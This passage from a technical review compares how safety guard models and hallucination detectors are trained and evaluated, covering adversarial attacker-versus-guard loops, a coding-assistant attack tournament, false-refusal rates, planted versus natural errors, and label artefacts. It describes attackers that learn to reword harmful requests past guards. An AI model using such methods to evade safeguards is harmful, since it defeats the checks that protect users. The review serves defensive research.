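Much of DuoGuard's lead in English comes from one collection, RTP-LX, on which DuoGuard scored 91.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 48.5. Without it, the lead falls from 11.5 points to 5.2. DuoGuard's training data also included the training sets of two of the other collections, so it had learned how their annotators applied their policies. Llama Guard 3 scored higher than DuoGuard on OpenAI's test set and on XSTest, which measures whether a model rejects harmless requests that look harmful.

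The evidence that the contest itself helped is weaker. Scores in French, German and Spanish rose substantially after the first round, but 87% of the examples generated in that round were in those languages, so the extra data alone might explain the improvement. The paper doesn't compare DuoGuard with a classifier trained on the output of a generator that was never updated.

### Traces written with the answer in view

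GuardReasoner adds reasoning traces to human-labelled safety data. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the prompts, replies and labels from four existing collections, and asked it to write the steps leading to each label. This produced 127,544 examples with 460,659 steps, or about 3.6 steps each.

Unlike the teachers behind FaithLens and HalluGuard, GPT-4o saw the label. This keeps difficult examples that it would otherwise have misjudged. But GPT-4o also writes an argument for every wrong label, and the student learns to imitate those arguments.

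After fine-tuning on the traces, the guard judges each training example several times. The pipeline selects examples that the guard gets right only some of the time, then pairs a correct output with an incorrect one for preference training. Examples with more wrong outputs get slightly more weight, with all weights between 0.8 and 1.2. Three more guards, trained on different parts of the data, supply further hard examples.

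The table gives the average F1 over three tasks: recognising harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals.

| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from the largest collection | 74.3 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Labels from all four collections | 74.7 | 72.7 | 67.5 |
| Traces for all four collections | 81.0 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Traces, then hard examples | 82.0 | 82.6 | 84.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the full GuardReasoner method scores 16.5 points more than a guard trained on the same collections without traces. But that guard was unusually poor at recognising refusals, with an F1 of 56.6, compared with 87.7 for the one trained only on the largest collection. If a developer used the better of these two guards for each task, the average would be 80.6 and GuardReasoner's advantage would shrink to about 3.5 points. On harmful replies, training on traces alone scored 80.0, almost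 the same as the 79.8 from training on labels from all four collections.

GuardReasoner also scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. Part of that gap may come from GPT-4o's safeguards. General-purpose models often declined to judge harmful material, and GPT-4o rejected 37% of the requests on average. The team counted each rejection as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal", so some of the errors came from GPT-4o declining to answer rather than misjudging the material.

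The traces make the guard slower. The 8-billion-parameter version writes about 260 tokens per query instead of 17 and takes 36 milliseconds instead of 14 on an H100 graphics processor. These times probably come from processing many queries together, so a user waiting for a single verdict would wait longer than they suggest.

Liu and colleagues also used the traces to look for mistakes in the test labels. Three annotators relabelled examples on which GuardReasoner disagreed with the label, after reading its explanations. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's rose from 78.0 to 81.3 and Llama Guard 3's from 68.5 to 69.4. The corrections favour GuardReasoner because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors. They had also just read its arguments, which could have swayed them where the policy leaves room for interpretation.

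### A tournament between research teams

A single generator tends to repeat the same patterns. *Adversarial Arena*, a competition organised by Amazon, increased variety by having ten university teams build the opponents. Five teams built automated attackers that tried to get a coding assistant to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The other five built coding assistants that had to resist these attacks while remaining useful.

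In each of four tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender. Goyal and colleagues kept 19,683 of the 20,000 conversations after removing incomplete ones. A program first checked the assistant's code for known weaknesses. If it found none, three experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. The program can flag safe code by mistake, so some safe code probably counted as a successful attack.

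The scoring discouraged two easy ways to win. An attacker's success rate was multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. For a defender, the formula was

score = share of attacks resisted × (usefulness / 100)⁴.

An assistant that refused everything would resist every attack but score close to zero. Even a drop in usefulness from 100 to 90 lowers a defender's score by 34%.

Conversations involving different attackers were slightly further apart in meaning than those involving the same attacker (0.32 against 0.29 on the team's measure). The scoring didn't keep attacks evenly spread over the two goals, insecure code and help with cyberattacks. Most attackers found insecure code easier to obtain and concentrated on it in the later tournaments.

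Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations in which the assistant had behaved safely:

| Measure | Training conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 9,942 | 72.6% | 86.0% |
| Malicious requests refused | 13,336 | 57.1% | 73.9% |

These gains are 13.4 and 16.8 percentage points, which the paper reports relative to the starting scores as 18.47% and 29.42%. The experiment tunes the assistant itself, not a classifier that checks it. The labelled conversations could also train such a classifier, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't report how often the tuned assistant refuses harmless requests, although the tournaments penalised defenders for losing usefulness.

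### False refusals in newer guards

A guard model trained against stronger and stronger attacks could improve its score by rejecting more of everything, so the share of harmless requests it refuses matters as much as the share of attacks it stops. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured both for guards trained in a closed loop, where four attackers learn to reword harmful requests while four guards learn to stop them. Each model's reward is compared with the rewards of others on its side facing the same task. Only one guard is used after training.

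The first results column gives the share of 1,725 test prompts on which the attack succeeded, and the second gives the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that were refused.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| WildGuard | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuned on fixed data | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One guard against one attacker | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Full method, four against four | 4.6% | 3.8% |

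The full method halved the attack success rate compared with WildGuard without refusing more safe prompts. The assistant refused 2.1% of safe prompts with no guard, so the guard added about four refusals in 250. A version with one attacker and one guard did only slightly better than training on fixed data, which suggests that most of the improvement came from having several opponents and from how the method compares their rewards.

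In this loop, a classifier acts as the judge of whether an attack produced a harmful reply. Pahwa and colleagues used different classifiers for the final test, and a second one gave a similar result, with 5.3% of attacks succeeding. This makes it less likely that the guard was merely fitted to the judge used in training. But as they acknowledge, the guard inherits that judge's blind spots. If the judge labels a harmful reply as harmless, the attack isn't counted as a success, so the loop doesn't steer the attacker toward similar attacks.

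*FORK* (2026) also alternates between updating an attacker and updating a guardrail. The guardrail improved mostly in the early rounds, after which 32.7% to 37.5% of attacks still succeeded. The system completed 81.5% to 85.6% of harmless tasks with every version of the guardrail, so the improvement didn't come from blocking ordinary work. These figures come from only 65 pairs of examples, all used in training. The strongest attacker differed between guardrail versions, which is a reason to test against old attackers as well as the latest.

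Doubtful labels remain a problem in these loops, and one solution is to discard unclear cases. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains a guard to enforce policies on AI agents. It discards cases that its verifier can't judge, uses a language model to label the rest, and then trains the guard on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden actions. Discarding unclear cases should make the labels more reliable, but it may also leave the guard with few training examples where the policy is hardest to apply.

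Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, instead write separate judging instructions for each new threat. Their system updates a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that the security company Sangfor uses commercially. When people confirm a new kind of failure, language models use at least 30 examples of it to produce about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The judging instructions define the boundary between harmful and harmless content for that threat, for example by separating instruction in how to gamble from academic or anti-gambling discussion.

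The harmless half of the data is designed to limit false refusals. When the guard is trained on a new harmful subject, every harmless example is about the same subject, so the guard can't succeed by flagging the topic. The pipeline also uses the current guard's mistakes to rebalance the data, because a guard tends to either miss most harmful messages or block most harmless ones when a threat is unfamiliar.

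According to Ming and colleagues, an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers having to take over. Its language models base new data on failures found by customers, security staff and a monitor of live traffic, which ties the generated examples more closely to problems that arise in use. Unlike the generators in DuoGuard and *Peer Pressure*, these models don't train against the guard.

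## Tests on errors that nobody planted

A high score on planted errors is weak evidence about natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one type of detector on HaluEval's planted errors and on two collections of natural errors, apparently testing it each time on new examples from the same collection. It reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval but only 66% to 69% on the natural errors. To find out whether training on planted errors helps with natural ones, researchers need three scores:

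| Score | Training errors | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Planted | Planted |
| Transfer score | Planted | Natural |
| Natural-training score | Natural | Natural |

Subtracting the transfer score from the held-out score shows how much the detector's score drops on natural errors. Subtracting it from the natural-training score shows how much a developer could gain by paying people to label natural errors.

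A detector can lose accuracy because of three changes between training and use. The museum notice gives an example of each:

- A new generator: another model also turns the winter closing into a year-round one, but words it differently.
- A new error type: the training errors all had altered dates, while the museum's chatbot mostly invents details, such as a café.
- A natural base rate: half the training answers were false, but only one in fifty of the chatbot's answers is.

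Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so a study that reports only balanced accuracy can't show the effect of rare errors.

### Corrupted news summaries

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, measured all three scores on two collections of news summaries. CNN/DailyMail summaries have several sentences and stay close to the article's wording. Each XSum summary condenses a BBC article into one heavily reworded sentence.

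They built two kinds of training set, each with 40,000 to 50,000 examples. For the first, fixed rules planted errors by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by negating a sentence. For the second, they used a paraphrasing model's tenth-best rewording of each reference summary, which is more likely to contain a mistake than the best one. Those errors count as provoked under this report's definitions. They trained three small detectors on each set and tested them on summaries that people had checked. The table gives the range of scores across the three detectors, and guessing would score 50%.

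| Collection | Training errors | Accuracy on held-out examples | Balanced accuracy on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Planted by rules | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Provoked | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum | Planted by rules | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum | Provoked | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, the detectors were almost useless for catching natural errors. Further training didn't reliably help. In the CNN/DailyMail experiments, accuracy on held-out examples rose steadily during training, while accuracy on natural errors jumped up and down. A developer who used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training would therefore be choosing almost at random.

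Goyal and Durrett attribute the losses to error type. About 60% of a strong summariser's errors on XSum added information from outside the article. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors came from garbling an event while merging sentences. One summary said two boys were "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced errors about events almost only by swapping pronouns.

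Wrong labels probably contributed to the XSum result. The rule-based method treats reference summaries as faithful, but an earlier study found that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries weren't. Most of the "clean" training examples therefore contained errors, and the detectors may have learned to accept the added details they were supposed to catch.

Training on 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries worked far better than training on planted or provoked errors, where the best detector reached 54.2%. The best detector trained on the human labels reached 78.7%. It learned from the exact words that people marked, while one that learned only from whole-summary labels reached 65.6%.

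This advantage did not carry over to CNN/DailyMail, where the best detector trained on XSum's natural errors scored only 55.9%, compared with 76.7% for one trained on errors planted in CNN/DailyMail summaries. Planted errors from the application where a detector will be used can therefore be better training data than natural errors from a different application.

A change of summariser mattered much less. Goyal and Durrett tested detectors on XSum summaries from each of four summarisers. Detectors trained only on other models' summaries averaged 79.7, and those also trained on 200 summaries from the summariser under test averaged 79.2. All the summarisers were trained on the same collection, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes.

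### Labelling real summaries with a large model

A pipeline can avoid the mismatch in error types by collecting real model output and having a large model label it. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) used five summarisers of different sizes to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. Google's FLAN-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then labelled whether each article supported its summary, producing 1.4 million labelled examples. Including weak summarisers ensured a good supply of errors. FLAN-PaLM labelled 68% of the smallest model's summaries as unsupported, compared with 14% of the largest model's.

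The team compared this method with four that corrupt human-written summaries. They took 100,000 examples based on CNN/DailyMail articles from each, half labelled as flawed. They added each set to ANLI, the collection of human-written trick statements that FaithLens also used, and trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on each combination. The test summaries came from ordinary summarisers and had human labels.

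The scores below are ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen faithful summary above a randomly chosen flawed one. Guessing scores 50, and the proportion of flawed summaries in the test set doesn't affect the score.

| Added to ANLI | CNN/DailyMail articles | BBC articles | All five test collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| FactCC (rule-based changes) | 84.2 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
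| DocNLI (swapped words and names) | 80.6 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| FactEdit (phrases refilled by a model) | 83.0 | 74.0 | 78.4 |
| Falsesum (phrases refilled by a model) | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| Real summaries labelled by FLAN-PaLM | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

On articles from the same source as the training data, Falsesum's planted errors worked as well as real ones. On BBC articles, every set of planted errors made the detector worse than ANLI alone, while the real summaries made it slightly better. Over all five collections, real summaries improved the score by 4.4 points. (The paper's results table prints 6.4, apparently by mistake.)

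The BBC test somewhat favours the real summaries. All five summarisers had been trained on XSum, so their summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles had the same style as the BBC summaries used for testing. The planted errors were in summaries of a different style.

Gekhman and colleagues also separated the effects of realistic text and correct labels. Falsesum's labels needed checking. For example, one article described a waterlogged sinkhole that had nearly swallowed a fire engine. Falsesum changed "sinkhole" to "water" and labelled the result as an error, although the article arguably supports it.

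| Training texts | Labels | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Original | 80.8 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 |
| Real summaries | FLAN-PaLM's, with some flipped at random to match Falsesum's accuracy | 85.5 |
| Real summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 |

Correcting the labels of the planted errors closed most of the gap, so a good validity check might make planted errors nearly as useful as real ones. The experiment may also understate the harm from wrong labels, because it flipped labels at random. A pipeline's labelling mistakes are usually tied to particular kinds of example, and Chen and colleagues found that such mistakes harm detectors much more than random mistakes do.

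Nearly all of FLAN-PaLM's labelling mistakes were errors it had missed. Experts checked 50 summaries that it had labelled as flawed and 50 that it had labelled as faithful, and agreed with 49 of the "flawed" labels but only 40 of the "faithful" ones. Filtering the examples made the labels more accurate but did not improve the student. Trained on all 1.4 million examples and ANLI, the student scored 87.8, above FLAN-PaLM's 84.9.

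In image restoration, where a model reconstructs a picture from a degraded measurement, the drop in detection performance on real errors was also modest. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector only on planted false details. Its ROC-AUC was 91 for planted details that contradicted the measurement, 77 for those consistent with it, and 73 for real restorations.

### Planted errors in peer reviews

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, tested the effects of natural errors, a new generator and a natural base rate on their detector. The detector is meant to flag false statements in peer reviews of conference submissions and ignore matters of opinion. The submitted paper is the grounding document.

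The pipeline draws on 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Three language models divided nine broad kinds of error into more specific types, and people decided which overlapping types to merge. The final list has 205 types, each with an instruction for planting it. Qwen3-32B finds a type that suits a sentence, rewrites the sentence, and checks that its meaning has changed. It doesn't compare the new sentence with the paper, so the pipeline would label the sentence as an error even if the paper supported it.

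The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these examples, which raised its F1 for whole reviews from 62% to 90% on planted errors in NeurIPS reviews. A prompted GPT-5.2 scored 68%. Four existing detectors were right on 51% to 52% of reviews, about the same as guessing.

To test a new generator, the team had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B plant the errors instead:

| Test reviews | Errors by Qwen3-32B | Errors by Mistral-Small-3.1 | Errors by Llama-3.3-70B |
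|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 89.8% | 87.8% | 91.7% |
| ICLR | 89.1% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

F1 changed by two points at most, although recall on Mistral's errors was three to four points lower. The detector evidently doesn't depend much on Qwen's style. But the other generators used the same instructions and list of error types, so this test doesn't measure how well the detector finds unfamiliar kinds of error.

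### Twenty errors in 1,161 real reviews

For the test on natural errors, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS reviews with the papers they discussed. Without seeing any detector's output, the experts found hallucinations in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. Lin and colleagues then tested detectors trained only on errors planted in ICLR reviews.

| Detector | Flawed reviews caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Alarms that were right |
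|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on planted errors | 16 | 264 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 flawed reviews, but it also flagged 252 clean ones, or 22.1% of the clean reviews. A person would have to check about 14 flagged reviews to find each flawed one. Its F1 was 13.7%, while Claude's was 85%.

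With only 20 flawed reviews, the catch rates are uncertain. The trained detector caught all 20, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 83%. Claude caught 17, which is compatible with anything from 62% to 97%. So the results don't show that the trained detector misses fewer errors than Claude, or than the same model without training, which caught 19. The false-alarm figures are more reliable because there were 1,141 clean reviews. Training reduced false alarms by a quarter for the larger Qwen model and by a third for the smaller one.

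Training seems to have helped less with natural errors than with planted ones. After training on ICLR reviews, Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy rose from 63% to 86% on errors planted in NeurIPS reviews, but only from 83% to 89% on the real reviews. The untrained model already caught 95% of the natural errors, compared with 61% of the planted ones, so it had little room to catch more of them. The two tests may also have used different prompts or evidence, since GPT-OSS-120B flagged about 80% of the clean reviews in one and 33% in the other.

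The experts may have found mainly the obvious errors, because checking a review against a long technical paper is hard. Any error they missed would count as a false alarm when a detector caught it. A separate check suggests that detectors didn't often catch errors the experts had missed. The team ran a fine-tuned detector on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and had experts inspect 200 of the passages it flagged. The experts confirmed only 11 (5.5%), even though the detector had shown them where to look.

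In one confirmed case, a reviewer asked why the paper had set a threshold at 0.5, when the threshold was actually 0.2. All 11 cases fit the pipeline's list of error types, but this is weak evidence that the list covers natural errors, because the detector that found the cases was trained on those types.

Some false alarms occurred when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewers. The pipeline had planted errors only in reviews that agreed with the conference's overall assessment of the paper, so its training data may contain too few of the unusual but faithful reviews that a detector must handle in practice.

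The natural errors in this test were made by people, or at least appear in reviews submitted as human work. Language models may make different mistakes, so the test shows that training on planted errors can transfer to natural ones, but not that it transfers to a chatbot's errors.

### Precision when errors are rare

The low share of correct alarms comes mostly from the base rate. For a detector with a given recall and false-alarm rate,

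precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The detector trained on ICLR caught 85% of the NeurIPS reviews with planted errors and flagged about 13% of the clean ones. Half of the test reviews were flawed, so 87% of its alarms were right. If only 1.7% of reviews had errors and these two rates stayed the same, about 10% of its alarms would be right. The higher false-alarm rate on real reviews explains only the remaining drop from 10% to 7%.

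The next table keeps the detector's results on the real reviews, 100% recall and 22.1% false alarms, and changes the base rate.

| Flawed texts | Example | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | The NeurIPS reviews | 7% |
| 8.3% | Answers by the best legal system on the civil code | 29% |
| 14% | RAGTruth responses by OpenAI's models | 42% |
| 50% | A balanced set of planted errors | 82% |

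The detector could flag no more than 1.8% of the clean NeurIPS reviews for half its flags to be correct. A stricter threshold might achieve this, but the detector would probably miss more errors.

The base rate in the training data can also affect how often a detector flags text. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines nine human-labelled test sets covering six tasks and measures how well seven detectors find hallucinated text. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where about four-fifths of the examples contain an error, scored an F1 of 0.55 on a set of summaries in which 91% of responses were flawed. On RAGTruth's questions, where most answers are clean, it scored 0.07. It marked text as hallucinated in nearly every response, so it raised many false alarms on the clean answers.

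In some applications, natural errors are too rare to test on. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, studied four kinds of text that the travel company Expedia generates, such as summaries of customer-service conversations. The production data had too few hallucinations, so they used GPT-4o to plant some. Fine-tuning a small detector on planted errors improved its scores, but they could show this only on other planted errors.

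The correct sentences still showed how often GPT-4 raised false alarms. It gave 6.8% of the 1,393 correct sentences the worst possible rating, mainly because single sentences left out part of the context. At that rate, if one sentence in a hundred were false and GPT-4 caught every false one, only 13% of its alarms would be right. Developers can measure false alarms this way before they have collected any natural errors.

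### Natural labels from another task

Goyal and Durrett's detectors trained on natural errors did badly on a second news collection, and Huang and Lane found a similar pattern across tasks. Two of Huang and Lane's detectors, trained on RAGTruth's human labels, did well on RAGTruth's questions. The table compares those scores with the average over three tasks outside RAGTruth: open-ended questions, biographies and translation.

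| Detector | Training errors | F1 on RAGTruth questions | Average F1 on the three other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Natural, from RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| LettuceDetect | Natural, from RAGTruth | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| FAVA | Planted | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA | Provoked | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | None, prompted | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Outside RAGTruth, the detectors trained on natural errors had no clear advantage over the others, and GPT-5-mini did better than all four detectors. The detectors differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The scores on RAGTruth questions are far above the 52.7% that Niu and colleagues reported for a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B at marking exact characters, probably because the benchmark gives full marks for leaving a clean answer unmarked. If so, a detector that never marked anything would score above 0.8 on those questions.

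### Mixing planted and natural examples

A developer with a few thousand natural errors would want to know whether adding planted ones helps, and how many to add. The studies that test transfer don't answer this:

| Study | New generator | Natural errors | Natural base rate | Training on natural errors, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and Durrett | Only for detectors trained on human labels | Yes | No | Yes |
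| Gekhman and colleagues | Not separately | Yes | No | Yes, with a model's labels |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in human reviews | Yes | No |
| Huang and Lane | Not separately | Yes | Varies by collection | Yes, but with different detectors |
| Jing and colleagues | No | No | No | No |

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the ratio of planted to natural errors in a hallucination detector's training data. Hallucination Self-Play comes close. It adds planted errors after training on RAGTruth's human labels and gains a little on RAGTruth, but it doesn't vary the ratio. In Gekhman and colleagues' comparison, adding 100,000 planted examples to ANLI lowered the overall score for three of the four corruption methods. That result may not hold for natural errors, which ANLI doesn't contain.

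Belikova and Rykov call for controlled tests of how well detectors handle differences in the way data are made. One such test could train the same detector on 2,000 labelled natural responses plus 0, 2,000 or 20,000 planted examples. Another version would add 2,000 more natural responses instead, to show whether planted examples improve the detector as much as natural ones do. Each version would be tested on natural errors, at their usual base rates, from the same application and from a different one. Labelling the 4,000 natural training responses would cost about $13,300, based on the earlier rough estimate of $3.33 per response for two readings.

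## Audits of what the labels give away

A detector may do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones because it has learned a construction artefact, such as a phrase the generator overused. Builders can look for artefacts before they have collected any natural errors. In the basic audit, they train a classifier on the answers and labels without the grounding document. Without the museum notice, nobody can know whether "closes on Mondays throughout the year" is faithful, because some museums do close every Monday. If the classifier can still predict the labels of new examples, the answers probably contain artefacts.

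The test comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports a second one, contradicts it or does neither. To build the datasets, researchers showed people a premise and had them write a sentence for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier could label many of these sentences correctly without the premise, because people fall into habits when they write for a given label. For example, one person writing for the "neither" label added a motive, saying that a woman was selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the test on ten datasets and recommended it for every future dataset.

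A classifier can score above chance even when the data has no artefact. It might reject "visitors under 16 pay £900" because the price is implausible, and that knowledge would also help it detect natural errors.

### Clues in machine-written text

Text written by language models gives away its label more often than text written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that people had followed when writing a well-known inference dataset. A small classifier without access to the premise correctly labeled 72% of the human-written sentences and 86% to 96% of the machine-written ones. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%.

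GPT-4 often contradicted a premise by saying that people were in a pool. The word "swimming" appeared 16,281 times in the training set made with GPT-4, 92% of the time with the label "contradiction". In the set made with each model, a classifier that looked for only ten words was right more than 60% of the time.

A dataset can have accurate labels and still contain cues that give them away. In a hand check of 300 examples, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% of those in the human set. Testing on a new generator's output may not expose the problem either, because classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. Lin and colleagues' peer-review detector kept its F1 score when other models inserted the errors, but it could have been relying on patterns common to the models' output.

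The three models' sentences were raw output, without the filters most pipelines apply, but the study still shows how strong the clues can be before anyone tries to remove them.

### Falsesum, a worked case

In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) tried to plant errors that look just like human writing. Their pipeline blanks out phrases in a sentence from a human-written news summary, and a small language model fills the gaps. During training, the model learns to restore the original sentence. To plant errors, a program removes the correct phrases from the list suggested to the model, so the model has to use the wrong ones or invent something. This turned a sentence about two judges pleading guilty to fraud into "Many of the children face federal fraud charges."

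The team then ran the source-free audit on their data and on two older collections: FactCC, where the errors come from fixed rules, and DocNLI, where they come from swapping words and names. The table shows how often each classifier was right without seeing the article, so lower scores are better.

| Source-free classifier | FactCC | DocNLI | Falsesum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner label | 50.8% | 53.6% | 50.0% |
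| Averaged word representations | 60.4% | 70.4% | 56.1% |
| Small network that reads words in order | 68.3% | 73.0% | 57.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 82.2% | 78.5% | 69.4% |

Falsesum has the fewest clues by every measure, but RoBERTa still does far better than chance on it. The two simple classifiers find fewer clues in FactCC than in DocNLI, while RoBERTa finds more. Because a weak classifier can miss clues that a stronger detector would find, the classifier used for the audit should be at least as capable as the detector. Utama and colleagues used RoBERTa-base for both.

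They also read 200 of the planted errors. Of those meant to garble information from the article, 86% were actual errors, as were 81% of those meant to add something new. In the rest, the model had chosen a phrase close to the original or guessed the missing one correctly. So about one planted error in six was faithful to the article, and the share would be higher among those that a detector missed.

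The two findings may be connected, because a generator trained to write plausible sentences leaves fewer clues but is also more likely to write something true, which is then wrongly labelled a hallucination. These wrong labels can make a dataset look cleaner in the audit, because when the generator reproduces the original text, the classifier has no clues to detect.

The amount of leakage doesn't determine how useful the data are. Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples from each collection to a standard inference dataset and tested the resulting detectors on four sets of machine-written summaries. The average score was 74.2 with Falsesum, 69.0 with FactCC and 55.4 with DocNLI. FactCC had the strongest clues to its labels, as measured with RoBERTa, yet it was much better training data than DocNLI.

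A source-free audit also can't reveal clues that depend on how the answer relates to its source, such as copied wording. The detector trained on FactCC tended to pass any summary that closely copied the article's wording, and on one group of such summaries it did little better than guessing. Copied wording may also mark Hallucination Self-Play's faithful answers. To find such clues, a builder has to sort the test examples by their overlap with the source and score each group separately.

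### Removing the clues

In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) found two strong clues to the labels in their own data and repaired them. Their dataset covers answers an AI assistant writes after using a tool, such as a database, with the tool's output as the grounding document. In one class of error, the assistant offers to do something none of its tools can do, and 99.0% of these answers ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like". The team reworded the endings and added similar offers to correct answers, along with tools that made the offers possible.

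Two other classes could be identified by length, since answers with unsupported additions were longer than correct ones and answers that left out something important were shorter. For these, the team made "clean twins", which keep the answer word for word and change its context so that the answer is correct. If the answer said that a museum "closes on Mondays throughout the year", the twin's context would include a notice saying that the museum closes every Monday. The label then can't be identified from the answer alone, as with the altered passages in the Hallucination Diagnosis Generator.

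Twins are made by editing the source instead of the answer, so the edits could leave clues to the label in the source. A careful builder would therefore also run the audit with a classifier that sees only the source.

A 2-billion-parameter detector trained on the repaired data had an average F1 of 95.4 when classifying whole answers as correct or as containing one of three kinds of error. The same model trained on RAGTruth scored 72.0. Most of the difference may come from learning the task, but some could come from clues that the repairs missed. A source-free score for the repaired data would help separate the two.

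### An overlap score that needs the right answer

Benchmarks can have artefacts too, which can make a detection method look better than it is. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods on six collections. Most of these methods look for signs of hallucination in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than judging the text itself.

The results are AUROC scores (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one. Gekhman and colleagues reported it on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two faithful ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

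On HaluEval, a simple score of word overlap with the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words, reached 0.98. In the setup Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested, the model's prompt contained both the correct and false answers. A method that reads internal states could pick up the difference in wording without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

The 0.98 is less damaging to HaluEval than it sounds, because the overlap score needs the reference answer, and a false answer almost has to differ from it in wording. A deployed detector has no reference answer to a user's question. The result is a good reason to distrust tests that put both answers in the prompt, but only a source-free audit could show whether a classifier can tell the label from a single answer.

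One of the team's own methods, a small classifier trained on internal states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers and 0.62 when the model answered freely. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute most of the drop to the artefact. But the errors also changed from planted ones to the model's own, which may be harder to detect.

The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main results table also lists a 0.78, for a method that compares internal states across ten answers, and a 0.39. Most of the methods were still close to guessing.

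These results don't directly apply to detectors that compare an answer with its source. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter detector of this kind on RAGTruth's labels, and it had an average F1 of 78.9 on that benchmark. RAGTruth may also have been unusually hard for the methods in *PARALLAX*. The benchmark's labels are for responses by six models from 2023, so Llama-3.3-70B, whose internal states *PARALLAX* examined, was probably processing other models' mistakes.

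Classifiers trained on internal states do sometimes perform well. Two reached 0.91 on HaluBench, another collection without the correct answer in the prompt. The word-overlap score reached 0.77 there, so wording may explain part of that result.

### Length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone rivals many published methods for detecting hallucinations. Two models answered questions from three datasets without supporting documents, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. The table gives the average AUROC.

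| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how much the meaning varies across ten answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore (how much internal states vary across answers) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beat every measure of length, but Eigenscore didn't. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may mostly be a compute-heavy way of measuring length.

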